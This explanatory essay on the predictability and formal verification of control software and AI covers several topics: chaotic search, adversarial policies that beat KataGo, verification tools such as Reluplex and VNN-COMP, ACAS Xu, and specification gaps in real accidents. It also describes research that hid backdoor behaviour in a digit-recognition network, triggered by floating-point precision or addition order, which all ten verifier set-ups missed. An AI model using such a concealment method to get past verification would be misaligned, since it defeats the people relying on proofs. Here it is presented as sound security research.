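A contributor to *Stockfish randomicity* calls the program's search chaotic in this sense, which fits the way a new table size can change the move. Language models are similarly vulnerable, since a rounding difference can change one word and the rest of the answer follows from it. The vessel has some protection because its sensors measure the pressure repeatedly. A forecast for the next minute can start from fresh readings, so earlier errors don't keep growing.

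Size alone can make a computation too long for a person to work through by hand. If the feed network has a hundred thousand parameters, it performs about that many multiplications for each set point. A person doing one every ten seconds would need more than eleven days without a break. Going through Stockfish's 640 million positions at one a minute would take about 1,200 years.

The remedy depends on what makes the system hard to predict. If it is too large, an observer can predict it by running an exact copy on a fast enough computer. If it is sensitive to small differences in its starting conditions, the observer also needs better measurements, and even those extend the forecast only slightly. If the system is more competent than the observer, the observer can predict the outcome or the limits of its behavior instead of its exact action.

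Randomness doesn't rule out good predictions at those levels either. Suppose a pump can add a chemical to the vessel in 10,000 small pulses, and a physical random source gives each pulse a 50% chance of firing. Nobody can predict whether a particular pulse will fire, even with a complete copy of the software. But the expected total is 5,000, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50, so the total will be between 4,800 and 5,200 in all but about one run in 16,000. This calculation assumes the pulses are independent. If a fault made every pulse copy the one before, the total would be either 0 or 10,000.

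### Go programs that lost to odd strategies

In 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly downloadable program for playing Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. It played far better than human professionals, so predicting that it would win looked very safe.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but had no access to the parameters. It played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked that strategy and trained again.

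The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it when KataGo failed to protect it. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Yet the attacker played Go badly and lost to human amateurs. Human experts could also use the same strategy, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

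Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had begun some of its training games from ring positions. The resulting network never lost to the original attacker, but more training raised the attacker's win rate from zero to 92%. Another ring attacker won 56% of games against a KataGo network from May 2024, with KataGo examining 65,536 positions per move.
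- The researchers alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. The final network beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. A newly trained attacker then won 81% of games when the network examined 512 positions per move, after using less than 5% as much computing as the defence.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. Ring attacks beat that as well.

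*Beyond the Board* (2024) also describes a failure that has nothing to do with rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't recapture, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position, so the attacker's trapped group comes back to life.

Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is that these programs learn by playing against themselves, so they may never explore the positions that a very different opponent would create. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, and their win rates don't carry over to later programs. They also deliberately searched for KataGo's weaknesses, which wouldn't happen in a chemical plant without sabotage, so their results can't be used to estimate how often a feed network would fail in normal service. But a contaminated batch can produce readings unlike any in the training data, and a long record of success on ordinary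 batches is weak evidence of how the network will handle them. KataGo's moves remained legal throughout because the limits on its moves didn't depend on understanding the position.

### What an observer can learn from behaviour alone

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study mathematically how well an observer can predict an AI system's decisions after its environment changes. The observer has seen the system's decisions and their results in the original environment, but can't look inside the system. Bellot et al. assume that the system picks whatever it expects to work best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the original environment. They call the system *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision after the change, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all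 but one.

To rule out a decision, the observer has to show that the system would rate some alternative higher under every set of beliefs that fits the data. In the paper's example, an AI chooses between two treatments, and 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Among those patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. A new drug then gives everyone that level of blood pressure.

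The observer doesn't know what the AI believes about the other 60% of patients, because nobody has seen how those patients respond at the new level. The AI might expect treatment 1 to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from 20% to 80%. The advantage of treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from −40 percentage points (40 − 80) to +80 (100 − 20). Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either choice. If 90% of patients had started at that level, with the same success rates, the advantage would be at least 35 points (90 − 55), and the observer could rule out treatment 0.

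Past behaviour is a better guide to what a system will do under new conditions when those conditions were already common in the data. Observing the system in several environments also helps. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision if the only information available to the observer and the system is that something will change, not how. The same is true if the system may have an unknown goal of its own.

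The result applies only to someone who has to rely on behaviour. An engineer with a copy of the feed network can enter strange readings and see what it does without knowing anything about its beliefs, but still has to think of the right readings to try. An operator who has only last year's log is in a similar position to the paper's observer. Possible contamination in the next batch is close to the kind of unspecified change for which the log can't rule anything out.

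### Consistency and predictability in AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured the consistency of such agents separately from their predictability. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each agent tried each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

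The score for consistency of outcome is the average of (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup> over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on each task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1 on it, as does an agent that fails all five. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Every model had a low to moderate score, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

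The study measured predictability by asking each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. Two main scores were computed from these ratings. *Calibration* measures how well the ratings match actual success rates, such as whether tasks rated 80 succeed about 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and rates every one of them 70 is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone find the failures.

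Calibration clearly improved in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on the customer-service tasks, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave ratings that were better than chance for deciding which results to accept, and only modestly so.

These scores measure a narrow kind of predictability. The agent gives its rating after it has acted, so a reliable rating helps a person decide whether to check the work but can't warn them beforehand. The rating also covers only whether the agent succeeded, not what it did. Consistency can provide that warning if someone can run the tasks in advance. An agent that always fails on the same 40% of tasks has the same accuracy as one that fails 40% of the time on every task, but people can learn which tasks not to give the first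 agent.

### Feeling able to predict a system

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire that measures how predictable a system seems to the people who work with it. They rate six statements, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior", from 1 to 7. Two statements concern whether they have seen enough of the system to predict it (epistemic predictability), two concern whether it behaves consistently (aleatory predictability), and two concern whether they can tell overall what it will do (effective predictability).

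In a first study, 200 people saw a made-up program sort coloured shapes into two classes. Their ratings differed between versions of the program designed to be more or less predictable. In a second study, another 200 people saw a working program label 20 restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. They then predicted its labels for new sentences and filled in the questionnaire.

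For some participants, the researchers added random noise to the word scores. These participants predicted the labels much less accurately, but rated the program as just as predictable. People whose explanations highlighted the important words in colour felt better able to predict the program than people who saw the same information as a bar chart, but predicted it no more accurately. Across all 200 people, the simple correlation between felt predictability and accuracy was only 0.05. A more flexible statistical model did find that higher ratings went with moderately better predictions, and that people who trusted the program more predicted it less well.

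Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive and mistook it for knowledge of the program. They had no such intuition about the shapes. A plant operator could make the same mistake by assuming that the feed network responds to a rising temperature as an experienced person would. Operators see far more than 20 examples, so their impressions may be more accurate than those in the study. Asking operators to write down the next set point before it appears on the screen would test this.

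## Verifiability: what can be proved about a controller

An operator's forecasts of the feed network can be right every day for a year and wrong the next morning. A proof about the network would cover every input that its assumptions allow, including readings that the plant has never produced. Such a proof has four parts:

- a *model*, which describes the program mathematically, and sometimes the computer or the plant as well
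- *assumptions* about what can happen, for example that the pressure reading always lies between 0 and 4,000 kPa
- a *specification*, such as "the valve is never open while the pressure is high"
- an *argument* that the model meets the specification in every case the assumptions allow.

A tester instead runs the real system on chosen inputs. If a thousand inputs pass, the tester knows about those thousand and has to guess about the rest. But tests use the actual equipment, so they can reveal a miswired sensor that a proof would miss if its model assumed correct wiring.

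### An interlock with eight cases

An interlock is a rule that blocks an action while some condition holds. Suppose the vessel's PLC has an interlock on the feed valve with three yes-or-no inputs: whether the controller requests feed, whether the pressure is high, and whether a technician has turned a bypass key for maintenance. The program opens the valve if the controller requests feed and either the pressure is not high or the bypass is on. The specification is that the valve is never open while the pressure is high.

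| Feed requested | Pressure high | Bypass on | Valve | Meets the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Closed | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Closed | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Closed | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Closed | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Open | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Open | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Closed | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | **No** |

The last row is a counterexample, and a tester who had tried only the other seven would have found no failures. The engineer can fix the program by removing the bypass from the rule, or keep the program and add the assumption that nobody turns the key while the plant is running. Under that assumption, only the four rows with the bypass off remain, and all of them pass, so the proof is valid, but the plant's safety now depends on who has the key.

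Many interlocks also have a memory. Suppose the engineer removes the bypass and makes the interlock stay shut after a high reading until someone presses a reset button. The PLC now stores one value, "tripped", and runs two lines in every scan:

1. Set "tripped" to yes if the pressure is high, or if it was already yes and nobody is pressing reset. Otherwise set it to no.
2. Open the valve if the controller requests feed and "tripped" is no.

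Engineers can verify a program like this by *model checking*. The software begins with the starting state, works out what every possible input would do, and records any new state that results. It does the same from each new state until no more appear. This program has two states and eight inputs, so the software examines 16 combinations. Because these include every step the program can take, the result holds for runs of any length, including runs where someone presses reset at a moment no tester thought of.

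If a programmer put the two lines in the wrong order, the model checker would find the mistake at once. When the pressure first became high, the valve line would still use the old value of "tripped", and the valve would stay open for one more scan. This would violate the specification, which never allows the valve to be open while the pressure is high, even for a scan that may last only 20 ms.

### Why repeating the same output is not enough

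The engineer could finish that table because it has only eight rows. Determinism would not have helped much if the table had been too long to finish. Suppose a controller reads 41 sensors, each sending a 16-bit number. It can receive 2<sup>656</sup> combinations of readings, or about 3 × 10<sup>197</sup>. A computer checking a billion billion combinations every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10<sup>35</sup> of them.

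If the controller is deterministic, the engineer never has to test the same combination twice, but a result for one combination doesn't show how the controller will handle another. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives the general result that a verifier that can only submit inputs and look at the outputs must, in the worst case, try every input before it can guarantee anything. If it skips an input, some other deterministic program would give the same answers to all the tests and fail on the skipped input.

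A proof can avoid this by using the program's structure. For example, if the controller's last line caps the set point at 500 litres an hour, a one-line proof covers all 2<sup>656</sup> combinations.

### Bounding the output of a neural network

A neural network also has structure that a proof can use, because it repeats a few simple operations many times. One of the most common is the ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a very small network with one input, x, and one output:

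y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

The assumption is that x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the specification is that y is at most 0.3. The simplest method carries a lower and an upper limit through each operation:

1. 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2.
2. 1 − 2x also lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2 as well.
3. The sum is therefore at most 0.4.

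This limit is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The two ReLUs can't both reach 0.2 at once, because the first reaches it only when x is 0.6 and the second only when x is 0.4. The method doesn't account for this because it reduces each ReLU to a pair of numbers.

A verifier can recover the connection by splitting the range at x = 0.5. In the lower half, 2x − 1 is never positive, so the first ReLU is zero and the second is at most 0.2. In the upper half, the second ReLU is zero and the first is at most 0.2. In both halves y is at most 0.2, which proves the specification.

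The verifier can also avoid the split by bounding each ReLU with a straight line. For x between 0.4 and 0.6, the first ReLU is at most x − 0.4 and the second is at most 0.6 − x. Adding these bounds cancels x, so the sum of the two ReLUs is at most 0.2.

Each of these methods encloses the true outputs in a larger set that is easier to calculate. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that if the whole enclosure meets the specification, so does the real network. If part of the enclosure violates the specification, the network may violate it too, or the enclosure may just be too large, so the verifier has to split further, use a tighter shape or return "unknown".

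### ACAS Xu, the first large case

The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that needed less than three megabytes in total. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. The system then gives the advice with the lowest score.

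Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that such tests can't rule out faulty advice, because a network's inputs vary continuously and most values remain untested. But each network has 300 ReLUs, each of which either passes its input on or outputs zero, so checking every combination would mean 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. *Reluplex* also proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

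Their program, Reluplex, puts off splitting for as long as it can:

1. It looks for an input that would violate the property.
2. It starts with trial values for all the nodes, even if these break some of the network's equations or ReLU rules.
3. It repairs the broken rules one at a time, using an extended form of the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities.
4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, it splits the problem into one case where that ReLU passes its input on and another where it outputs zero.
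5. If some set of values satisfies every rule, Reluplex has found a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

Two of the ten properties were that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested, in about eight hours for one property and three and a half for the other. It took about 110 hours to prove a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four.

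Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The specification had been stricter than necessary. All ten properties concern a single piece of advice, not the outcome of a whole simulated flight.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the July 2026 results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Verifiers now get 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, some of which originally took days to solve. The best tools combine straight-line limits with splitting, as in the small example above, and run on graphics processors.

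The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The networks varied enormously in size:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flight controller for a small drone, with a stability check | 275 | 6 |
| Safety checks for common control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
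| Vision transformers, which classify images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGGNet-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The problems in the last row test only whether small changes to one particular image, in some cases to a single pixel, can alter the answer of a network with 138 million parameters. The control problems in the second row are harder in one respect, because the property must hold for every state in the allowed range, but those networks are tiny. The 94% success rate doesn't apply to networks in general, because competitors propose the problems and vote on them, and some sets leave out the easy ones. In one group of 60,000 robustness problems, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 even with 1,000 seconds for each.

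The vessel's feed network has about a hundred thousand parameters and twenty inputs. Its size alone wouldn't prevent a proof, but the range of inputs makes one difficult. Splitting each input's range in half produces about a million regions to check, and splitting it into ten parts produces 10<sup>20</sup>. A proof is therefore much more realistic for readings close to normal operation than for every reading the sensors can report.

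The engineer might also want to prove that a higher pressure reading never leads to a higher feed when the other nineteen readings stay the same. This property compares two runs of the same network. The competition's older specification language couldn't express such comparisons directly, but its 2026 version can. The organizers included 50 problems of this type about ACAS Xu.

Language models are still too large to verify as a whole. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with five small open models and found that verifiers did not yet scale to an entire model. They instead checked one layer at a time, using a separately constructed set of inputs for each. Separate results like these don't combine into a proof about the text the model produces.

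Verifiers have bugs, like other programs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and a newcomer called Agate gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. In the long term, the organizers want every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

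### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem (1953) to argue that nobody can verify AI. The theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. For any given property of this kind, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether the program has it.

For example, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever output a set point above 500. Given any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P and then outputs 600 if P finishes. The new program never exceeds 500 only if P runs for ever. An algorithm that could check the limit for every program could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

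Despite the theorem, an engineer may be able to prove properties of a particular controller. The engineer has to verify only one program, and may have written it so that the proof is easy. A verifier can also return "unknown" for programs it can't handle. The theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory, but a PLC has finite memory, and a trained network that performs a fixed list of operations always finishes. An algorithm for checking them therefore exists in principle, although it may take far too long.

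A newer argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly don't. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow as a single string. The theorem is that any fixed, reliable proof system has some threshold for n above which it can't prove any statement of the form "this string complies with the policy and its complexity is greater than n".

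The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n.
2. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one, and print the string that the proof was about.
3. That program would need only a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes few digits to write down.
4. For large n, the program would be shorter than n, although the string's complexity was supposed to be greater than n.

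The contradiction depends only on the claim about complexity, not on compliance with the policy. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had published the result about complexity in 1974, as Hasan acknowledges. Hasan concludes as a corollary that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity, but this doesn't follow. For example, a policy might require that the set point not exceed 500, and a record might contain a million random sensor readings followed by a set point of 412. The record is extremely complex, but a verifier only has to compare 412 with 500, and it can check every other record the same way.

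Hasan concludes that systems should attach a proof to each output. That can be a good design, but it needs a different justification, such as that it takes less work than proving something about every input at once. For the feed network, the number of cases is a much bigger obstacle than either theorem.

### Proofs about exact numbers and machines that round

The proof that y is at most 0.2 used exact arithmetic, so it may not hold on a real computer, where rounding depends on the order of addition. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) notes the same limit in its proofs, which apply to a copy of a model that uses exact fractions and do not establish that every computer will produce identical bits.

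Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited the gap to hide behaviour in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They built in the sum 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup>, which comes to 0 with 32-bit numbers and 1 with 64-bit numbers, and used the result to switch the hidden behaviour on. The network was right on 98.11% of test images at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

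Other versions responded to the order of addition. One, running on a graphics processor, had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. The researchers tested ten verifier set-ups on their networks. All ten missed both the hidden behaviour that depended on precision and the hardest version that depended on order, though that version never misbehaved in any environment the researchers tried.

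These were deliberate attacks, and ordinary rounding errors are usually tiny. The small network above had a proved limit of 0.2 and a required limit of 0.3, so rounding would have to add 0.1 to break the specification. In such a short calculation, 64-bit errors are around 10<sup>−16</sup>. An engineer can leave a similar margin for the feed network but must also prove that rounding in that network stays within it, because a supplier who wanted to hide something could design the network so that rounding exceeds the margin.

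Determinism helps here. Szász and colleagues prove that the simple method of carrying limits through each operation gives limits that contain the machine's real output, if the machine always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. This is another reason to run the feed network on its own computer with fixed software. Szász and colleagues also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and makes rounding errors easier to limit.

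Verifiers also round their calculations. Katz and colleagues used ordinary computer arithmetic in Reluplex because exact fractions were at least ten times slower. They regularly measured the accumulated error and rebuilt the equations when it passed 10<sup>−6</sup>, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. In the 2026 competition, an input could violate a property in a verifier's calculations but narrowly satisfy it in the organizers' reference software. The organizers accepted such a counterexample if the difference was at most 0.0001, but did not let it overturn another tool's proof.

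### AI-written proofs

Until recently, large formal proofs also required years of expert work. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people write each step of an argument as code, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The program checks steps written by an AI system in the same way, so the system can make thousands of wrong attempts without any of them getting into the finished proof.

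In 2026, AI systems took over much of the writing of computer-checked proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of copies of its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. A project led by mathematicians had been expected to take years. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that the startup Axiom Math used many AI agents to turn the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of checked code.

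Smaller projects have become very cheap. Around the start of 2026, Josef Urban, who works on automated reasoning, used a language model to produce about 130,000 lines of checked topology in two weeks for roughly $100 in subscription fees.

People still have to check that the computer proved the right statement. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library. People also have to check the assumptions. According to Inc. Russia, Axiom Math assumed three published theorems when it extended the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis to wider classes of numbers. The computer's check therefore depends on those theorems being true and correctly translated into code.

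Nobody seems to have published an AI-written proof of that size for plant control software. Chip designers already use formal verification, and a PLC program with a few hundred timers and interlocks is much smaller than the Stacks Project, so cost is becoming a weaker reason not to try. But a plant's engineers have to write their own specification, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means. Proving a statement about the vessel's pressure also requires a model of the chemistry.

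For neural-network controllers, AI has so far helped more visibly with writing the verifiers. A team of two at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and had no incorrect results. But a user who accepts one of its proofs has to trust AI-written code, whereas a Lean user only has to trust the checker. Making verifiers easier to write also doesn't reduce the number of boxes that a proof about the feed network might have to cover, which is 10<sup>20</sup>. That would take a better method or a network trained to be easy to verify.

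## When the proved property is not the one that matters

Suppose the vessel also has a relief valve, which a PLC can open to let gas out. An engineer proves that the PLC commands the valve to open within 200 ms of any pressure reading above 3,000 kPa. Months later, residue blocks the narrow line that connects the vessel to the PLC's pressure sensor. Gas trapped in the line holds the reading at 2,600 kPa while the real pressure climbs past 3,000 kPa. The PLC still meets its specification, but it never opens the valve because it never receives a reading above 3,000 kPa.

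The engineer verified the PLC program but did not validate it. The National Academies committee defines verification as checking that a system was built correctly, and validation as checking that it is the right system for its safety purpose. To validate the relief valve's specification, the engineer would have to compare it with the plant, for example by asking maintenance staff how the sensor line has failed before, or by shutting the line off during a test to see whether any alarm sounds. More work on the proof would not help, because the specification covers only the sensor reading, while the danger comes from the actual pressure.

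### Five gaps between a proof and a safe plant

A correct proof about the relief valve could miss the hazard in at least five ways:

- *Wrong requirement.* The pressure must stay below 3,000 kPa, but the specification lets the PLC wait until the reading has already passed 3,000. A PLC could obey it perfectly in a plant that breaks the limit every week.
- *Wrong model of the plant.* The engineer may have calculated that the open valve releases gas faster than the reaction produces it. If a contaminated batch reacts twice as fast, the pressure may keep rising with the valve wide open.
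- *Broken assumption.* The engineer assumed that the reading matches the pressure, and the blocked line makes that false.
- *Unproved surrounding parts.* The proof covers the PLC program. It doesn't cover the valve, the wiring or the software that loads the program into the PLC.
- *Single steps instead of a sequence.* Every change to the feed set point may stay within its permitted size, but thirty permitted increases in a row could produce more heat than the cooling system can remove.

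*What Went Wrong?*, a book about accidents in process plants, describes a real case much like the blocked line. A site used its ordinary water supply for firefighting. If the supply pressure fell, an alarm sounded and staff switched to another source. When someone shut off the supply by mistake, the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm never sounded. The designers had wrongly assumed that losing the supply would always lower the pressure. The alarm detected low pressure correctly, but they needed it to detect that no water was available.

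### Warsaw 1993: braking logic that worked as specified

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The official Polish accident report, in a transcription from the University of Bielefeld (1996), explains how the aircraft's braking logic contributed.

The A320 has three ways to slow down on a runway. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift and press the aircraft onto its wheels. Thrust reversers direct engine thrust forwards. The wheels also have brakes. Spoilers or reversers that opened fully in flight could cause a crash, so each system has conditions meant to keep it off until the aircraft is on the ground:

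- The spoilers extend if both main landing legs carry enough weight to compress their shock absorbers, at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels on both legs turn faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers deploy only if both shock absorbers are compressed.
- In their normal mode, the wheel brakes work once the wheels on both legs turn fast enough.

The crew had heard three warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and added about 20 knots to their approach speed. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 10. The crew banked right against the crosswind, and the right leg touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway. The left leg came down firmly nine seconds and 755 m later. During those nine seconds neither condition for the spoilers was met, and the crew could not override the logic. The wheel brakes took about four more seconds to start working. The aircraft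 left the runway at 72 knots.

The high speed made the delay worse because the wings kept producing lift, which kept weight off the left leg. The spoilers would have removed that lift, but they could not extend until the leg carried more weight.

The investigators found no fault in the aircraft before the crash. They gave the crew's decisions as the cause, since the pilots could still have abandoned the landing, but found that the braking design and gaps in the operations manual had influenced those decisions. The accident is only partly an example of a bad specification, but it shows what a proof could have missed. An engineer could have proved that the spoilers never extend unless both legs meet one of the conditions, but the crew needed a guarantee that the spoilers do extend whenever the aircraft is on the runway.

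These two requirements conflict if the sensors don't always show correctly whether the aircraft has landed. A rule that required weight on only one leg would have released the spoilers sooner at Warsaw, but it would also have made it easier for a faulty sensor to release them in the air. Engineers have to weigh these risks before there is anything to verify. The vessel has the same problem, because a lower shut-off threshold protects better against high pressure but stops production unnecessarily more often.

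Writing the logic out formally can still help. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the crew manual's description of the brakes into a precise notation, which exposed ambiguities and missing cases in the text.

### ACAS Xu: from single pieces of advice to whole encounters

Each proof about the ACAS Xu networks covers a single piece of advice. A network can satisfy every such property and still advise a turn too late, or change its advice a few seconds later. Whether the aircraft hits another depends on the whole series of advised turns and on how the aircraft responds to each.

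Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters. They made the problem easy for the system. Its sensors were perfect, its aircraft obeyed each turn instantly, and the other aircraft, called the intruder, flew in a straight line at constant speed. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the two aircraft came within 500 feet (about 150 m) of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Then they worked backwards:

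1. They divided all the unsafe situations into about 1.27 million groups, according to the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds, the last advice given and whether the aircraft were changing height relative to each other.
2. For each group, they calculated where both aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier situations, with positions, speeds and headings rounded to a grid, and kept only the ones where the system would have given the advice that led to the unsafe situation.
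4. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier situations remained, that group was unreachable. If the trail led back to two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, then an ordinary encounter could end in a near-collision.
5. They replayed each such encounter on the original networks without rounding, to check that the rounding hadn't caused it.

The search usually found a real unsafe encounter in less than a minute. In one, the system's own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way in time, even though the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into danger. The second kind is more worrying because the system caused the near-collision.

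Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which the system was safe. They proved in 32 minutes that no encounter was unsafe when the aircraft carrying it flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). This proof applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs, so a manufacturer relying on it would have to build the rounding into the product. They found an unsafe encounter in the original system at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

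Random simulation under the same ideal conditions used batches of 1.5 million encounters, the same number as in earlier testing of the networks. With both aircraft at the same height, a batch contained about 17 unsafe encounters on average. When the aircraft were changing height relative to each other, only about one batch in fourteen contained any. In 150 million simulations with both aircraft at the same height, there was no unsafe encounter in which the system's own aircraft flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backwards search found one at 882 feet per second.

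These results apply to an early prototype, and they don't show that aircraft would be safer without it. Developers often judge such systems by whether they reduce the total number of near-collisions, and a system can do that while causing a few new ones. But the unsafe encounters show that proofs about single outputs can be correct without ruling out the main hazard. In a study of a plant, described later, individually approved actions similarly led to a shutdown.

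### Bugs in three verified systems

Programs with machine-checked proofs also depend on code nobody has proved correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or a server crashes. The researchers read the code, tested the systems with faulty network traffic and disk errors, and checked whether a bug in one system also appeared in the others.

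They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and clients | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in two pieces |
| Tools used to run the verification | 3 | A build tool reported success after the proof software had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A test checked a condition that was always true |

Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite new data with old. When Fonseca and colleagues reported this, the developers replied that the guarantee still held if the network behaved as assumed. They were right, but users needed the system to work on the network it actually used.

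The bug in IronFleet's build tool was worse in one way, because it could hide any other error. The proof software supplied with IronFleet crashed because it came with incompatible libraries. The build tool then accepted every program, including one that asserted a falsehood, and a developer would have seen an ordinary successful build.

One specification bug is disputable. IronFleet's program made sure that each request took effect only once, but the specification didn't require this. The researchers switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they knew about the omission and didn't regard the only-once guarantee as part of the property they were proving. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

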